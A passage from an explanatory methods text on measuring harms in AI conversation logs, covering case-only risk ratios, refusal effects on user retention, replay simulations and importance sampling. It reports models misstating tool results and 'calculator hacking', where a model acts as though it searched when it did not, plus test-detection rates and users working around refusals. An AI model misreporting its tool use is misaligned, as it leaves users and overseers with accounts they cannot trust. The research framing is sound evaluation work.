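The true risk ratio then lies between 1 and the odds ratio. If every conversation had memory on, the overall risk would be an average of the risk in conversations that really had memory on and the risk the others would have had, which is no higher. This average therefore cannot exceed the observed risk with memory on. By the same argument, the risk if every conversation had memory off cannot be lower than the observed risk with memory off. The true risk ratio is the first overall risk divided by the second, so it cannot exceed the observed risk ratio. This holds whether the controls come from the whole base or from survivors, and the harm does not have to be rare.

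A company can use the upper limit to judge how much harm switching memory off could prevent. If lonely people do keep memory on more often, memory could account for a ratio of at most 2 within topics, and switching it off would prevent at most 272 of the 832 harms. The lower limit of 1 only restates the claim that memory never prevents harm, so it isn't evidence. In Jun and Lee's data from Rio de Janeiro, being out of school might multiply the chance of joining a drug gang by as much as 15, or might make no difference.

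Both claims could fail for memory. A stored note about a past psychosis could violate the first, which is the monotonicity assumption discussed earlier. The second could fail if people with such a history switch memory off on a doctor's advice, which would make the unexposed group the riskier one and the odds ratio too low.

### Cases alone, when chance set the condition

A company that turns memory on for a random half of conversations removes the confounding, hidden or not. It also removes the need for controls, because the investigator already knows how common the exposure is in the base. Yada (2017), in *Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group*, gives the formula. If E is the exposed share of the population,

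risk ratio = (exposed cases / unexposed cases) × (1 − E) / E.

When E is one half, the last factor is 1, so if 67 of 100 harmful conversations had memory on, the risk ratio is 67/33 = 2.0. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/67 + 1/33) = 0.21, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3.1. If the company had given memory to only 10% of conversations and 18 of 100 harmful ones had it on, the risk ratio would be about the same, (18/82) × 9 = 1.98.

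The experiment doesn't require anyone to read controls, classify topics or know the size of the log. It still has to be large, because at the memory log's rates it takes about 1.2 million conversations to produce 100 cases.

The formula alone does not make the ratio causal. Yada applied it to unemployment and suicide among people in their twenties in Japan, taking the share who were unemployed from the labour force survey. Unemployment was not randomly assigned, so anything that leads to both job loss and suicide would still confound the result.

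Randomisation also cannot correct for a biased search for cases. *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* explains that a case-only result can be interpreted only if the cases are the ones a full study of the population would have found. If users reported 30% of harms with memory on and 10% of those with it off, as in the earlier example, about 86 of every 100 reported cases would have memory on, and the ratio would again be 6.

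The exposed share of conversations must be measured at the time of each harm. Suppose a company gives a feature that has no effect to a random 10% of conversations in one week and 90% in the next. Traffic is the same in both weeks, but a news event raises the number of harms from 20 to 80. On average, 2 of the first 20 cases and 72 of the next 80 would have the feature. When the weeks are pooled, 74 of the 100 cases have the feature but only half of all conversations do, so the feature appears to nearly triple the risk. Calculating the risk ratio separately for each week gives 1 both times.

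### Prompts that the same model sometimes refuses

At any temperature above zero, a model picks each word partly at random, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and grant the same request in another. Kireyev used this randomness to test whether refusals drive users away. For example, one request for a cartoon episode appears word for word in ten conversations with a GPT-4 model, which refused it nine times and complied once.

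In Kireyev's study, the exposure is a refusal in the model's first reply, and the outcome is whether the user sends another message. He compared conversations whose prompts had similar embeddings and similar scores for risky content. His main estimate also includes prompts without a close match. For that estimate, he predicted from the text how likely the model was to refuse and how likely the user was to continue. The estimate is correct in large samples if either set of predictions is correct. The data cover 354,127 conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections. Some models appear in more than one sample of conversations, so there are 19 combinations of model and sample.

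Thirteen combinations had enough refusals, and enough variation in them, for a precise estimate. Refusals clearly reduced the share of users who continued in seven of these, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. These are some of the 13:

| Model | Change in users who continue (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
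| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| Llama-13b, before any chat training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Adjusting for the prompt made a large difference for some models. With Koala-13b, users who received a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than others, but adjustment reduced the gap to 3 points. Refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and people who send those tend to leave early whatever the reply.

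The positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to come from persistent users. After a refusal, 78% of their non-empty messages repeated the request or tried to get around the refusal. When Kireyev paired only conversations from different users, the estimate shrank to +1.9. Users of several models also often sent the same prompt in a new conversation. Kireyev counts someone who does this as having left the first conversation, so part of the measured loss may come from people starting over.

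Chance is a convincing explanation of who got refused when the prompts were word-for-word duplicates sent to the same model under the same settings. It is less convincing when the prompts were only similar, because small changes in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Wording confounds the comparison only if it also predicts whether the user continues. The design also works worst for the strictest models. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that chance had little effect on which prompts it refused.

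The same comparison cannot show whether memory causes harmful replies. In Kireyev's study, exposure is random and the outcome is the user's choice. In the memory study, users choose their own memory setting, and chance affects whether a reply is harmful. If two identical prompts had the same setting and only one got a harmful reply, comparing them provides no evidence about the effect of memory.

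The logic does apply when the exposure is something the model did earlier in the conversation, such as searching the stored notes or agreeing with a strange claim in its first reply. The investigator could match each harmful conversation to others with the same text, notes and settings up to that point. Matches will be scarce because conversations diverge quickly. If 1% of the 832 cases had a match, the study would have about eight usable cases.

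A company with access to the model would not need twins if it ran the same context many times and counted how often the model made each choice. If the model searches the notes in 30% of runs, a conversation in which it searched them gets a weight of 1/0.3, and one in which it did not gets 1/0.7. These are the inverse probability weights from case-base sampling, but they account for everything the model could see. Given the context, the model's choice is random, so exchangeability holds for this exposure without labeling topics. The company would still have to leave out contexts in which the model always makes the same choice.

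### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

When a company replaces one model with another, the simplest check is to compare the rate of harm before and after. Williams and colleagues measured how much the weekly rate of each kind of misbehaviour varied while a single OpenAI model was live, and how much rates varied between each model and the next. The median variation was greater within a deployment than between adjacent ones, but above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was greater.

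A modest difference after a release is weak evidence about the new model, because the comparison also reflects changes in what users ask and in the models' settings.

As described earlier, the measured rate of hateful content rose by a factor of 3.3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues had models answer sampled conversations again, the simulated rates were 12.2 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5 and 20.2 for GPT-5.1, a factor of 1.7. The new model apparently did produce more hateful content, but the change in how it answers a given conversation may account for only this smaller factor. The rest of the measured rise could reflect different users, different settings, earlier replies in the same conversation, or flaws in the simulation.

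In another case, simulation supported the before-and-after comparison. GPT-5.2 misstated what its tools had returned 65 times per 100,000 turns, and GPT-5.4 did so 207 times. GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations was 198, so new users can explain little of the rise.

### Generating the reply again

These simulations are the closest an investigator can get to seeing both outcomes for the same conversation. Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from a recent model's traffic and kept each conversation only up to that message. A new model then wrote the next reply, and an AI judge with fixed instructions labelled it. After the new model's release, the same judge labelled its real replies so the researchers could check their forecasts.

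The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). Three of its six errors were ties for extremist content, where no model failed on any of the prompts.

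Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, so even a forecast that only put them in roughly the right order would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates would not change from GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

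The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the reason, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own recent conversations again. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one did not for the categories with the largest errors, which suggested that the test environment differed from the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

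An investigator comparing two conditions also needs to check that the simulation of the unchanged condition reproduces its rate in the log. If it does not, the simulation is missing something. A flaw that affects both conditions equally cancels out of the ratio of their rates, but a flaw such as a missing browser tool would mainly affect the model that misuses that tool.

Agents are the hardest to rerun because their tools depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and an AI judge compared the real and simulated versions side by side. When the simulating model had only basic information, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past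 tool responses and read-only network access.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

Outsiders can use public conversations, but their forecasts are less accurate. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

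For the memory question, the company could take conversations that had memory on and generate the next reply with and without the stored notes. This holds the user, topic and history fixed, including unmeasured factors such as loneliness. Like risk-set sampling, it measures the effect on one reply rather than on the whole conversation. If memory causes harm only by making conversations longer, the two sets of replies will be equally dangerous even though the ratio per conversation is 2. The earlier turns also still reflect the notes. A user who wrote "it happened again" was relying on the assistant to remember, so a confused but harmless reply without the notes may differ from what a user who never had memory would have received.

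### The trap of re-running only the cases

Rerunning only the harmful conversations can be misleading. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that running the same input again can by itself change the result. They recommend comparing how likely an output is before and after a change, instead of comparing single outputs.

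Suppose every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful reply, and a new system prompt doesn't change that. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 100 will produce a harmful reply. If an engineer reruns those 100 with the new system prompt, the expected number of harmful replies is 0.1. The change appears to have fixed all 100, but rerunning them with the *old* system prompt would also have produced 0.1 on average. The original harmful replies occurred by chance, so each rerun still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one.

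Running the cases under both conditions avoids this error but not another. In the next example, the new system prompt makes risky prompts ten times safer and ordinary prompts ten times more dangerous:

| Prompts | Conversations | Harms, old | Harms, new | Cases re-run | Expected harms, old | Expected harms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
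| All | 1,010,000 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Across the whole log, the change makes no difference to the number of harms. But however many times the engineer reruns the 110 old cases under both system prompts, the ratio is 0.1. Most of those cases came from risky prompts, where the change helps. The ordinary conversations in which the new system prompt causes harm had mostly gone well under the old one, so few of them are among the 110 cases.

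The investigator therefore has to run both conditions on conversations from the base as well. One way is to draw 1,000 risky conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, and run each 1,000 times under each system prompt. Each risky conversation represents 10 in the log, and each ordinary one represents 1,000. With the old system prompt, the runs produce about 10,000 harms on risky prompts and 10 on ordinary ones. Dividing these counts by the 1,000 runs and multiplying by the weights gives an estimated 100 + 10 = 110 harms across the log. With the new system prompt, the runs produce about 1,000 harms on risky prompts and 100 on ordinary ones, which gives 10 + 100 = 110, so the ratio of the two totals is 1.

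If the investigator also includes every original case, each should have a weight of 1, because it represents only itself. The cases then contribute about 1.0 and 0.1 out of 110 to the two totals, so they hardly affect the answer. They are more useful for choosing what to test. If a case produces the harm in 300 of 1,000 repeated runs, something in its text reliably triggers it. Goethals and colleagues look for such triggers by replacing words or sentences with blanks and generating again. A change that helps in these cases still has to pass the test on the base.

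OpenAI's usual test takes its prompts from past failures, so it resembles a sample of old cases. That may partly explain why its forecasts were little better than guessing, although there were also only 13 of them.

The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. At the memory log's rates, a million replies for each setting would produce about 112 harms with memory and 56 without, if each run covered a whole conversation. The 95% interval for that ratio of 2 would be about 1.5 to 2.8. A judge would have to screen all two million outputs, and people would have to check the flagged ones.

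### Importance sampling for very rare outputs

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making the harmful output more common and then correcting for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by adding a pattern of internal activity associated with harmful replies. They generate replies from the unsafe version, q, and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model, p, was to write it:

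estimated probability of harm = average of [p(reply) / q(reply)] × harm,

where harm is 1 or 0. As a simplified example, suppose 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those. The estimate for the original is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that testing one reply per prompt can make a model look safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable reply. With 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

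To compare two conditions, an investigator can use the method to estimate the probability of harm for each conversation under both, then average over a weighted sample of the base. Many conversations are necessary because the probability depends heavily on wording, so an effect measured on one version of a prompt may not hold for another. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but for one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings it was 19%.

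The unsafe version must also fail in the same ways as the original model. If the original sometimes confirms a delusion gently and the unsafe version does so only bluntly, gentle confirmations will almost never appear in the sample, and the estimate will usually be too low. The risk is greater in a comparison, since a single unsafe version may reproduce the original's failures better with memory on than with memory off.

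The method requires access to the model's weights, so in practice only the developer can apply it to a closed model. Angell and colleagues tested it on small open models and single replies, and checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per prompt, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a different technique in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly rewriting the end of a reply, favouring versions closer to the rare behaviour, and combining samples drawn with that preference set to several strengths. So far they have tried it on a small model that writes children's stories, with hard-to-read stories as the rare event.
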